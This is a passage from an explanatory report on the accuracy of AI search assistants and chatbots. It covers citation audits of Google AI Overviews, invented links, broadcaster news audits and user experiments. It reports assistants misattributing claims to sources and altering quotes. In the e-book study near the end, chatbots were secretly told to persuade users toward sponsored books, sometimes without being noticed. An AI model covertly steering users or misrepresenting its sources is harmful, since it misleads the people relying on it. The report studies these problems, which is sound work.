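| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| The cited pages disagree with each other | 1.4% |

The last three rows add up to 11.0%, or about one claim in nine. One contradicted claim was that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon. According to a cited page, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

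Much of the apparent conflict between 11% and 56% arises because the first is a share of claims, while the second is the share of correct overviews with at least one unsupported statement. Xu and colleagues found a similar figure when they counted by overview: 58% of those they checked had at least one unsupported claim. The average overview has 13 claims, so even a low rate of unsupported claims affects many overviews.

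A real difference remains when both audits count claims, since Oumi found 33% of claims unsupported. Part of that difference must come from what each audit accepted as support. Oumi compared claims only with the passages Google had linked to, while Xu and colleagues used the full text of every cited page. They passed a claim if any of those pages backed it, even indirectly. Their questions were probably also easier to find sources for. More than a third of the overviews they checked were about sports, and a trending match or film usually gets plenty of coverage, unlike the obscure facts in SimpleQA.

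The 11% could be too high. Xu and colleagues couldn't read pages on Facebook, YouTube and similar sites, which made up 14% of the links. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5%. Some weather forecasts were also wrongly marked as unsupported, because the cited pages had changed by the time the researchers downloaded them. But the step that split overviews into claims missed about a sixth of the facts, and nobody knows how many of those were supported. People rechecked 100 of the verdicts and agreed with 98, and both mistakes had favoured Google.

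Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the cited sites was largely unrelated to whether those sites supported the claims. On their credibility scale from 0 to 1, the sites cited in overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all the links on the first page of results. But people mostly read the top of the page. In searches where the researchers could score the first link, it averaged 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the sites cited in the overviews for those searches.

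Scrolling down to the ordinary results is also a poor way to check an overview's sources. Grossman and colleagues found that, on average, only 18% of the pages that appeared in either the overview or the first page of ordinary results appeared in both.

### Health questions and the strictness of the judge

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, found much weaker support when they sent Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test based on realistic health conversations. In one, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. Google's overview told the parent to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised.

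The researchers used the public version of HallOumi, which found support for only 47.1% of the cited statements they could check. They also had people judge 100 of the statements, which gives an independent test of the model. People considered 67 of them supported, and HallOumi agreed on 51 of those, or 76%. Of the 33 that people considered unsupported, HallOumi passed 3, or 9%. If *p* is the true share of supported statements, HallOumi should therefore pass

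0.76 × *p* + 0.09 × (1 − *p*)

of them. Setting this equal to 0.471 gives a *p* of about 57%, and Agnoli and colleagues report 56.7%. With only 100 statements to calibrate on, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between 45% and 69%. Another 21% of all the statements in the overviews were factual claims with no citation at all.

If HallOumi++ made mistakes at these rates, the same correction would raise the share of supported claims in Oumi's audit from 67% to about 86%, close to the 89% that Xu and colleagues found. This correction is probably too large, because HallOumi++ is a newer model and its makers' small hand check suggests that it makes fewer mistakes. But the correction shows how much the measured share of unsupported claims depends on how strict the judge is.

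Strictness can't explain the whole difference. Xu and colleagues found support for 95% of health claims, more than in any other category, but they had only 74 health overviews, all from trending searches. The HealthBench questions averaged 44 words and often described one patient's circumstances. A page about a disease in the news is easy to find, but few pages cover a particular combination of symptoms, drugs and age. Agnoli and colleagues also tested each statement only against the pages cited for it, so a page cited elsewhere in the overview didn't count as support.

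Overviews with better-supported statements did not give better answers when scored with HealthBench's marking schemes, which doctors wrote. The correlation between support and the combined score for accuracy and completeness was 0.01, and 0.06 on shorter questions. Overviews without citations earned 40.4% of the available points, and those with citations earned 39.2%.

Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini may answer mainly from memory, or write the answer first and look for citations afterwards. The cited pages may also be out of date or differ from the doctors' advice. A simpler explanation for at least part of the weak correlation is how the answers were marked. About 89% of the accuracy points that overviews lost were for leaving something out, and whether a page supports the sentences in an answer has little to do with what the answer omits. Still, a reader who took citations as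 a sign of a better health answer would have been mistaken here.

### Links to pages that never existed

Chatbots without search are known for inventing references, and search assistants do it too, though less and less. For *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) opened the links in research answers from ten systems, mostly from 2025. When a link failed, they looked it up in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, the page had once existed, so they counted the link as dead; otherwise they counted it as invented.

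Between 3% and 13% of the links were invented, depending on the model. Two Claude models had the lowest rate, about 3%, and Google's deep research agent, which averaged 113 links per report, had the highest. OpenAI's deep research agent invented 3.5% of its links, and another 6.6% led to pages that had disappeared. Every failed link from four of OpenAI's ordinary search models appeared to be invented.

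Rao and colleagues also found that broken links are fairly easy to fix. They gave three models a tool that checks whether a link works, and let them replace the ones that failed. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, kept returning links that had already failed the check.

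Amani and colleagues analysed donated chats and tests with the same categories and found that only 1% to 2% of links were invented. The prompts and models differ from those in the earlier study, so comparing the figures gives only a rough estimate of the improvement. The true rate may be even lower, because some of the supposedly invented links came straight from search results, and a search engine is unlikely to list a page that never existed. Those pages had probably gone offline before the archive saved a copy. Almost all citations today link to a page that exists or once did, and a reader is far more likely to find that the page doesn't contain the claim than that the link was invented.

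## Answers to questions about the news

News is hard for search assistants because the facts are usually newer than the model's training data and many web pages about them are already out of date. In the largest audit by journalists, conducted in mid-2025, a fifth of the answers had serious accuracy problems. The study's headline figure of 45% also includes answers with poor sourcing, missing context or opinions presented as facts.

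### What the broadcasters counted

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the audit with the BBC. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The questions were based on what people had searched for, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?". Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, the broadcasters collected the 2,709 answers that journalists later rated, plus 353 answers to local questions that some broadcasters added. The percentages below cover only the shared questions unless stated otherwise.

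The 271 journalists rated each answer on five criteria:

- accuracy, including the accuracy of direct quotes
- sourcing, or whether the sources given support the claims
- whether the answer separates opinion from fact
- editorialisation, meaning value judgements that the assistant adds and that readers could attribute to the broadcaster
- context, or whether a non-expert gets enough information to understand the answer

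An answer could have no issues, some issues or significant issues on each criterion. An accuracy issue was significant if it "could materially mislead the reader", while a small slip counted as "some issues". An answer with no direct link to a source automatically had a significant sourcing issue.

This table shows the share of answers with significant issues. The figures for facts, quotes and context are calculated from the counts in the EBU's appendix. The quotes column covers only answers that contained a direct quote.

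| Assistant | Any criterion | Sourcing | Facts | Direct quotes | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 11% | 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 4% | 23% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 20% | 13% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 11% | 10% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% | 12% | 14% |

The EBU counts factual errors and misquotations together, and found serious ones in 20% of answers. Since 45% of answers had a significant issue of some kind, more than half of those had no serious factual error or misquotation. The journalists judged only half of all answers to be free of even minor factual inaccuracies.

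Gemini gave a quarter of the answers but 483 of the 848 with significant sourcing issues. Without Gemini, the share of answers with significant sourcing issues falls from 31% to 18%, and the share with a significant issue of any kind falls from 45% to about 34%.

Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it made a claim about its sources that was wrong or impossible to check, such as crediting a broadcaster while linking to a different site. No other assistant made these claims in more than 4% of its answers. The prompts may have encouraged them, because each one began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible". One Gemini reply included the phrase "drawing from NPR sources" but listed 11 sources, none of them from NPR. Few people name a broadcaster when they ask about the news, so ordinary users probably saw fewer of these false credits. The request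 seems less likely to explain the missing links.

Yet Gemini had the lowest rate of serious factual errors of the four, though its lead over Perplexity may be due to chance. Its users were about as likely to get correct facts as users of the other assistants, but much less able to check them. Audits of Google's AI Overviews similarly found that answers were correct more often than they were supported by their sources.

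### An outdated pope and altered quotes

Many of the errors came from old information. In late May 2025, five weeks after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that he was still pope. One of the two pages it cited was Wikipedia's article about Yle. Copilot told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that Francis was still pope and gave the date of his death in the same reply. When the BBC asked whether to worry about bird flu, Copilot said a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006.

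Assistants can also misquote people. During a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, a union leader said that her members "can't afford to have savage pay cuts". Perplexity's answer about the strike quoted her, under the heading "Key Quotes", as saying that they "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions". The meaning is close, but she never said those words. The answer also contained two quotes that the BBC couldn't find anywhere.

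Assistants did worst on stories that had changed quickly. 47% of the answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The broadcasters had to choose their questions well in advance, so they asked about few stories that were still developing, and the assistants might well have done worse on breaking news.

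### Better than six months earlier

The BBC had run a similar test on its own in December 2024, and the EBU compared its results with the BBC's part of the new study. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, too large a drop to be chance, even though the comparison covers only 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, including local questions. The share with significant accuracy issues fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance. Gemini's share fell most, from 46% to 25%, while ChatGPT and Perplexity didn't improve on accuracy.

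The assistants improved in the second round even though it used free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, while the first used paid ones. However, the first round was also harder because it included more fast-moving stories.

The assistants also refused to answer less often, with refusals falling from 3% of questions in the BBC's first round to 0.5% across the whole of the new study. The EBU linked this to NewsGuard's finding that chatbots with web search had stopped declining to answer.

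### Finding the article behind an excerpt

A test at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism produced a much higher failure rate. In February 2025, its researchers gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

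These figures measure whether a tool can identify where a piece of text came from, not how often its statements about the world are false. The same product can perform very differently on the two tasks. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 excerpts (67%), but a few months later the EBU's journalists found serious factual errors in 20% of its answers about the news.

Finding the source of an excerpt also suits a search engine better than a chatbot. Google can match a pasted excerpt word for word, whereas an assistant's short search query may leave out the exact words that identify the article. Some publishers had blocked some of the tools from reading their sites. A tool that couldn't reach an article had little chance of naming it and should have said so.

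The scoring adds to the difficulty. The researchers checked whether each tool had the right article, publisher and link, and labelled a reply "partially incorrect" if only some of these were right. For Grok 3, 154 of 200 citations led to error pages, sometimes after it had identified the article correctly. If the 94% includes replies that identified the right article but gave a broken link, broken links explain part of that figure.

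The test is more useful as evidence of how often assistants decline to answer. ChatGPT never declined and signalled doubt in only 15 of its 200 replies. Copilot was the exception, declining more queries than it answered. The paid tools, Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, gave more correct answers than the cheaper versions but also more wrong ones, because they declined less often. Search can produce the same trade-off on questions without an answer.

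The researchers said the test may not reflect how people use these tools. They ran each query only once and expected a second run to give different replies.

### The same questions every day

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* deals with that last problem. In 2026, the charity asked leading AI models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact staff scored the replies by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and "civic responsibility", which includes balance on questions that matter to democracy.

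The models answered many of the questions reliably and accurately. None repeated the main false claims that circulate about the more sensitive subjects. This is better than in Full Fact's earlier checks, when some models repeated falsehoods it had already corrected, but those checks started from known false claims.

In most of the remaining errors, models gave outdated figures or policies as current, or described rules that apply in one of the UK's four nations as if they applied in all of them. A reader in Scotland who gets the English rule has the same problem as Emily Bender's friend had with the advice nurse. These errors are hard to notice because the cited page may be official and correct.

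In a handful of cases, a model's answers were inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer. An audit that asks each question once can't detect this. If a chatbot gets a question wrong one day in ten, a single test will usually record a correct answer. The total error rate in a large audit should still be about right, because chance differences average out over many questions, but one answer on one day is weak evidence of how reliably a chatbot answers that question.

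The benchmark has only 22 questions, all about public life in Britain, so it can't give an error rate for news in general. People also ask chatbots about footage, and Full Fact reported that Grok misidentified a video of a fire in Glasgow as an incident in Tel Aviv.

### Newer models and same-day news

The EBU tested assistants that companies have since replaced, so its results don't measure the assistants of late 2026. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o in the study, but its free version had moved to GPT-5 by the time the EBU published. The EBU had good reason to choose free versions, since most people probably use them. In its press release, the EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. But it was still citing the October 2025 figures when it called for AI regulation in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that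 protect public service media* (2026).

The best evidence on newer models comes from *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study that tested six chatbots from 9 to 22 February 2026. Each day, a language model wrote 150 multiple-choice questions, each with five options, from that day's BBC articles in six languages. One question asked at what time and where on a certain road a Lamborghini had crashed in Kanpur, India. With search on, the chatbots answered correctly 88.1% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash scored 95.6%, GPT-5 85.0%, and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%.

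On the questions from the BBC's American and Canadian news, the models in that comparison were 89% to 97% accurate with search and 51% to 61% accurate without it. Even the lower scores overstate how much the models knew, because guessing among five options gives 20%.

Multiple choice also makes the task easier for chatbots with search. On one day in April, Suzgun and colleagues asked the questions both with and without the options. Accuracy fell from 87% with the options to about 71% when the chatbots had to write the answers themselves. The lower figure is closer to ordinary use, because people don't give a chatbot five options.

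But an answer counted as right only if it matched the BBC article, and 33% of the errors arose because the chatbot had used a different source with different details. A BBC Hindi article put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language sources put them at 10% to 12%. A chatbot that answered 10% was marked wrong, but its user might not have been misinformed. Another 39% of errors arose because the chatbot failed to find relevant material, and only 3% because it misread the correct source.

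Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, averaging 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other five languages. For Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any other site. Part of the gap comes from the subjects, since BBC Hindi runs more local stories. The researchers also sent all their queries from the United States, which may have brought up more English pages than a user in India would get.

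The assistants did much worse on questions that contained a false detail. Suzgun and colleagues changed one fact in each of 100 questions about American and Canadian news and added the option "Insufficient information to answer". Grok 4 got 70% right. GPT-5 got only 19% right, about what guessing would give, and accepted the false detail 64% of the time. One question asked what share of a policy plan the White House had carried out "according to the Heritage Foundation", when the figure of 53% came from another organisation. Answering 53% counted as a mistake, although the number was right. This scoring is harsh, and the researchers describe the results as suggestive, but people do misremember who said what.

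The chatbots rank differently on other tests. *Introducing NewsBench*, by the AI evaluation company Forum AI, reports at least one factual error in about 30% of answers on the company's own news benchmark. ChatGPT did best, with errors in 9% of its answers, compared with 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. In the Stanford test, Grok 4 came second and GPT-5 fifth. The two tests used different model versions and questions, and Forum AI's measure penalises long answers because one wrong date is enough to fail an answer. Neither ranking alone is a reliable guide to choosing a chatbot for news.

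### Journalists as judges

The EBU's raters worked for organisations with a stake in the result. Public broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences, and many try to block chatbots from accessing their sites. CBC/Radio-Canada, which took part in the study, is one of the Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI. The EBU and its members also used the findings to press regulators to act.

The journalists in the study didn't know which assistant had written an answer, which reduces the risk of bias against one company, but not against AI in general. Each broadcaster's project team then checked the significant issues its journalists had reported. This would have removed false alarms, but not found errors the journalists had missed. The broadcasters also lifted their blocks during the test, so the assistants could read more of their reporting than usual.

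The share of answers with significant issues ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another, so either the answers or the raters' strictness varied. DW, Germany's international broadcaster, found significant issues in 53% of answers, while the BBC found them in 37%. Both asked in English, so language can't explain the gap. But they rated different sets of answers, and the BBC's figure includes local questions, so there is no way to tell how much of the difference comes from the raters.

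Some of the complaints also matter more to a broadcaster than to a reader. The Dutch broadcasters objected when ChatGPT wrote of "positive developments" in the fight against climate change, because readers might attribute the judgement to them. Most readers would hardly notice. The assistants also named a dead pope as the current one, which is more serious and which anyone would see as an error. The 20% figure for accuracy problems is therefore easier to defend than the 45%. The Stanford test also found many errors, and it compared answers with an answer key instead of asking journalists for their opinion.

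### No human baseline

A bigger weakness is that none of these audits tested people on the same questions. Suzgun and colleagues wanted to but couldn't arrange it while the news was still recent. Without that comparison, an error rate of 20% shows that an assistant is unreliable, but not that its users would have been better informed without it. Someone who searched for the death toll in Myanmar and opened the first article might also have found an outdated number.

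Ordinary journalism might also do badly on some of the EBU's criteria. A radio bulletin contains no links, so it would fail on sourcing every time. The criterion is still fair for assistants, because they do no reporting of their own and their readers depend on the sources. But it would be misleading to compare the 45% with an assumed score of zero for the news. The EBU acknowledges that all media organisations make occasional errors of this kind, but argues that they also have procedures for correcting them. That difference matters because a newspaper can correct an article for everyone who reads it later, while someone who has already closed a chat is unlikely to learn that the answer was wrong.

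Two tests partly compare chatbots with search results. The Tow Center used only excerpts for which Google showed the original article among its first three results. The articles were therefore easy to find, but this selection guaranteed Google a perfect score, so the test can't measure how much better Google is. NPR compared chatbots with search results more directly, and the chatbots did better, but its test covered foreign propaganda rather than everyday news.

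For a proper baseline, ordinary readers would answer the EBU's questions using a search engine, and journalists would mark the readers' and the assistants' answers without knowing which were which. This would be the obvious next step for the study, which already has 271 raters.

### Who trusts the summaries, and who gets the blame

Alongside the audit, the BBC published a survey of British audiences, conducted with Ipsos. According to the EBU, just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trust AI to produce accurate summaries of information. That is too much trust in assistants that make serious errors in a fifth of their answers about the news, though most adults didn't say they trusted AI completely.

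YouGov's *Do the British public trust search engine AI summaries?* found a similar division earlier, in February 2025, when 42% of Britons considered the summaries trustworthy and 35% did not. The two surveys differed in subject and wording, so their figures can't show whether trust rose during the year.

The BBC also found that people blamed both the AI companies and the news organisations named in the summaries for errors in AI news summaries. If a summary contained errors, 42% said they would trust the original news source less. Such answers are weak evidence of what people will actually do, but they explain why broadcasters are so concerned that Gemini often credits them with claims they never made. Blaming the news organisation is sometimes fair, because an assistant can copy a mistake from a news site, but a reader who sees only the summary can't tell who made the error.

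About half of the American adults who get news from chatbots say they have come across information they believed was inaccurate, and about a third find it hard to tell what is true, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026). Checking an answer properly takes far longer than most readers would spend. Journalists in the EBU study reported that a single answer could take them several hours.

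## Shoppers using chat search or ordinary search: two randomised experiments

None of the news audits tested people who looked up the same facts with a search engine. Microsoft researchers had already run that kind of comparison for shopping in spring 2023. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) found that people using a chat tool decided in about half the time taken by people using a search engine. They chose equally well when the tool had its facts right, but followed it when it gave them a wrong answer.

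### Choosing between two SUVs

Participants imagined that they ran a delivery business in a city and needed a vehicle that could hold many packages but was easy to park. In each task they chose between two SUVs, such as the Kia Sportage and the Toyota RAV4. The right choice was the one with the higher ratio of cargo space (with all the rear seats folded down) to length.

The researchers recruited 90 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online jobs for pay. Each received $4, with no bonus for right answers. The researchers randomly assigned each person either a search engine that listed links from Bing or a chat tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which answered in sentences and showed its calculations. The chat tool couldn't refer back to earlier questions. It also couldn't search the web, because no company then offered outside developers an assistant that could,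 so its answers came from its training and had no citations.

Each participant did five tasks. The first four used random pairs of popular SUVs, and the researchers had checked beforehand that the chat tool usually got these right. The fifth included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, which they chose because the tool tended to get it wrong. GPT-3.5 often gave the 4Runner's cargo space with the rear seats up, which made the roomier SUV look smaller. Bing made a similar mistake at its launch, when it labelled Gap's unadjusted margin as the adjusted one.

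| | Search engine | Chat tool |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Queries per task | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Complexity of queries (1 to 5) | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Right choice, routine tasks | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Right choice, faulty task | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience (1 to 5) | 3.10 | 4.41 |

The complexity score counts the vehicles and measurements in a query, plus one point for asking about the ratio. A query that names both SUVs and asks which has the higher ratio of cargo space to length scores five. Chat users could ask the whole question at once, while many search users started by typing the name of one car. Search users needed fewer searches than the researchers expected because many of them found web pages that compared the two cars.

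Chat users liked their tool much more than search users liked theirs. Both groups gave their results similarly high ratings for reliability, although more than half of the chat users had just received a wrong answer. The survey didn't measure people's confidence in their own choices, but the reliability ratings suggest that most of the chat users who received a wrong answer hadn't noticed anything wrong.

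### Why the faulty task has to stand alone

Averaged over all five tasks, the chat users were right about 86% of the time and the search users 92%. These averages mean little, because they depend on the researchers' decision to make one task in five faulty. The two groups would have scored the same if about 6% of tasks had been faulty, though that figure is uncertain because the chat users' small lead on the routine tasks could be chance.

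The false-belief formula multiplies the error rate by the share of wrong answers accepted. On the faulty task, 27 of the 51 chat users got a wrong answer, an error rate of 53%. All 27 then chose the wrong SUV, so the acceptance rate was 100% and 53% of the decisions were wrong. With only 27 people, the true acceptance rate could be nearer 90%, which would still be very high.

On the routine tasks, only 4.7% of the chat users' decisions were wrong, so the tool's error rate multiplied by the rate at which people accepted its errors can't have been higher than that. Some of those wrong choices may also have been people's own slips. The figure is low because the tool rarely erred, so it is almost no evidence of whether people would have caught a mistake. The faulty task measures acceptance well, but not the tool's usual error rate, because the researchers looked for a task it got wrong. Search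 users chose wrongly about 7% of the time on both kinds of task, so the 4Runner comparison, though hard for the model, was no harder than usual for people.

The 24 chat users who got the faulty task right don't seem to have been better at spotting errors. Spatharioti and colleagues checked their queries and found that nobody who received a wrong answer asked again about the vehicle or its measurements.

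| Queries on the faulty task | Chat users | Got a right answer and chose correctly | Got a wrong answer and chose wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 30 | 7 | 23 |
| Two | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Four or more | 11 | 11 | 0 |

Most of the 23 people in the first row had pasted the question from the instructions, while the seven who got a right answer tended to put it in their own words. The tool always gave the same reply to the same query, so whether people saw the error depended on their wording. In a small 2023 experiment covered by The Decoder, ChatGPT's assessment of a news story also depended on how people phrased the question. ChatGPT users scored 5.83 on that fact-checking task, and Google users scored 8.37.

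The wrong cargo figure was also implausibly small for a large SUV, as an earlier version of the paper points out (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*). While designing the study, the researchers had found that telling the model to show its work helped people notice inconsistencies. They kept that instruction in the experiment, but it didn't help any of the 27 avoid the error.

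### Marking the doubtful numbers

For the second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues gave 120 people a chat tool and tested whether colouring the numbers in its answers could make them check those numbers. The researchers switched to GPT-3, an older model, because it let them see the probability the model had assigned to each token. They treated a number as doubtful if its probability was 50% or less. For a number such as 47.2, they used only the probability of "47". One group saw doubtful numbers in red, a second saw doubtful numbers in red and the rest in green, and a third saw plain text. Schemes with more colours had worked less well in pilot tests.

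To keep the first two of the three tasks easy, the researchers put the correct measurements in the model's hidden instructions. They left the measurements out only for the first query in the third task. The reply to that query was often wrong, with the wrong number in red, but anyone who asked again got a reply based on the correct measurements.

| | Plain text | Red only | Red and green |
|---|---|---|---|
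| Right choice, third task | 26% | 53% | 58% |
| Queries, third task | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Queries per task, first two tasks | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

Each colour scheme at least doubled the share of right choices on the third task. The 5-point gap between them could easily be chance, so there's no good evidence that adding green helped. Green may have slowed people down on the easy tasks, where those who saw both colours were somewhat slower than the plain-text group, while those who saw only red showed no clear delay. On the third task, only the two marked groups took longer to decide.

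Ideally, marking makes people check wrong answers and leave right ones alone. Among people whose first query asked for the whole comparison, 2 of 19 who saw plain text asked a useful follow-up question when the answer was right, and 2 of 19 did when it was wrong. With marking, 5 of 24 (21%) did when the answer was right and 15 of 31 (48%) when it was wrong. This is much closer to calibrated trust, though about half of the people who got a wrong answer with marking still didn't check it.

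Marking lowers the acceptance rate in the formula. All three groups used the same tool, so they should have faced about the same error rate. Wrong choices fell from 74% with plain text to 47% with red marking and 42% with both colours, which means acceptance fell by roughly 40%. People's ratings of the tool's reliability hardly changed.

However, the design in two ways makes the marking look more effective than it is. The researchers arranged for a second query to fix the error, whereas a real chatbot may repeat it. They also picked an error to which the model gave a low probability. Marking can't flag a mistake with a high probability, and a scheme that uses green would mark it as reliable. Spatharioti and colleagues acknowledge that these probabilities don't reliably track correctness, and that training on human preferences can make them worse. An assistant with search is also likely to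 give a high probability to an outdated number that it copies from a web page, because the number appears in the text it was given.

### What an old model can still show

GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and a current assistant would look up the 4Runner, so the 53% error rate doesn't apply to today's products. The acceptance rate may well be similar today, since it measures people's behaviour, but the experiment differs from ordinary use in ways that could raise or lower it.

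One difference is that the tool gave no sources. Participants who rated it as less reliable complained about this, and some might have opened a link if it had given one. Links might also have made the wrong answer more convincing.

The other is motivation, since someone spending their own money on a car has more reason to check than someone earning $4. The researchers argue that random assignment spreads any lack of effort evenly, so the difference between the groups should still be valid. This is only a partial answer, because a lack of effort can affect the results differently depending on the tool. Bored participants using a search engine still had to open a page and read off the numbers, while those using the chat tool could just copy the reply. Better incentives might therefore have narrowed the gap.

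### ChatGPT against Google

*A New Era of Online Search?* (Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, in which 1,526 Americans used either ChatGPT or Google for practical search tasks. The ChatGPT users were faster and more likely to find the right solution. *How Generative AI is Transforming Consumer Decision-making*, from the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions, gives more detail on what appears to be the same study, with 1,503 people in the analysis. Participants had to pick the best of three smartphones or theme parks according to set criteria. For theme parks, 59% of the ChatGPT users chose correctly, compared with 39% of the Google users.

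Guessing among three parks would be right 33% of the time, so the Google users did little better than chance. The SUV shoppers had done well with a search engine partly because ready-made comparison pages existed, while the information about theme parks was harder to find. So whether chat beats ordinary search depends on how well ordinary search works for the question, as well as on how often the chatbot errs.

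Only 12% of the ChatGPT users visited another website, compared with 73% of the Google users. The institute takes this as a sign that people trusted ChatGPT's recommendations without checking them. Trusting them helped on average, but 41% of the ChatGPT users still chose the wrong park. The published figures cover people's choices but not ChatGPT's replies, so we can't tell from them how many of those people followed a wrong answer and how many misused a right one.

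Participants still said they would rather use Google in future, which the institute attributes to habit and trust. The SUV shoppers had rated the chat experience more highly, but people can rate a tool well after a set task and still choose a different one next time.

Khodakov's master's thesis from Delft, *Comparing User Behavior in Information Retrieval Using Traditional Search Engines and LLMs*, tested a newer model. Students used either DuckDuckGo or Grok 4.3 to find a former student's thesis and identify apple diseases from photographs. As in the SUV study, the chat users were faster and more satisfied. Accuracy did not differ significantly, but the tasks were so hard that both groups mostly failed, so this isn't evidence that the tools are equally accurate.

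### Choices with no right answer

Most shopping choices have no single correct answer. Spatharioti and colleagues expected chat to have an even greater advantage in open-ended searches, where people work out what they want as they go, but the best test so far found the opposite.

In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) asked 362 people from New York and New Jersey to choose a live event from a catalogue of about 4,000. Some used menus and a keyword box like those on a ticket site, some used a chat assistant that retrieved events from the same catalogue, and some had both. To measure how much people valued the event they chose, the researchers asked them to decide between a ticket to it and various sums of up to $50, and honoured one of those decisions for one participant in 20.

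| | Menus | Chat | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search time | 2.75 minutes | 3.57 minutes | 2.91 minutes |
| Value of the chosen event | $27.93 | $24.97 | $30.44 |
| Satisfaction with the event (1 to 7) | 5.88 | 5.32 | 6.04 |

Chat users took longest and were least satisfied. Overall, the difference in value between chat and menus could be due to chance, but people who began with no particular event in mind got about $16 less value with chat. People looking for something specific did just as well with chat as with menus.

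Unlike the chat window, the menus showed people what was on offer. One chat user asked for food events, which the catalogue didn't have. On average, chat users explored 1.1 of the three broad categories (music, sports, and arts and theatre), compared with 1.9 for people with menus. This is some of the first experimental support for Shah and Bender's argument that a list lets people see the range of what exists, although the comparison was with a ticket site's menus, not a page of web results. Chat users also spent over a third of their time typing and waiting.

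Allu and Kagan tested GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and found that the newer models made no difference. The models only wrote the text around the results. The same retrieval system picked the events every time, so a better model could not have helped much.

In an experiment described in ProMarket, 265 people had 15 euros to spend on clothing from Amazon and could keep the change. Those who relied on conversational AI tended to spend more without getting better products.

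An assistant may also have been told to favour some products. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book through a search page or a chatbot running on one of five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored.

| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book |
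|---|---|
| Search page listed them near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot showed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people without being noticed | 40.7% |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison of chat with search, and the difference between them could be due to chance. Putting a recommendation in a chat window had little effect by itself, which is evidence against the idea that people simply defer to anything conversational. The effect came from persuasion, but no search page in the study had equally persuasive text, so the results can't show how much of that effect depended on the chat format.

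Only 22% of participants reported any bias when the chatbot openly pushed the sponsored books, and 15% did when it tried to hide this. People who had been persuaded were about as likely as the others to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. Some may have been happy with it, since a sponsored book isn't a wrong answer in the way that the smaller SUV was.

The label had a much smaller effect than the red numbers in the SUV experiment. The red showed people which number to look up again, and looking it up gave them the right answer. People who see a "Sponsored" label learn that someone paid for the recommendation, but not whether they would enjoy another book more.

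## Whether citations earn trust, and whether anyone opens them

The SUV shoppers used a chat tool that gave no sources, so the experiment couldn't show whether links make people more careful or just more confident. Other researchers have since varied the links while keeping the answers the same, and found that links raise trust slightly. Bad links do little to undo this, probably because few people open them. It is harder to tell whether people who don't open the links trust the answers too much, since many answers aren't important enough to check.

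### The same answers with and without links

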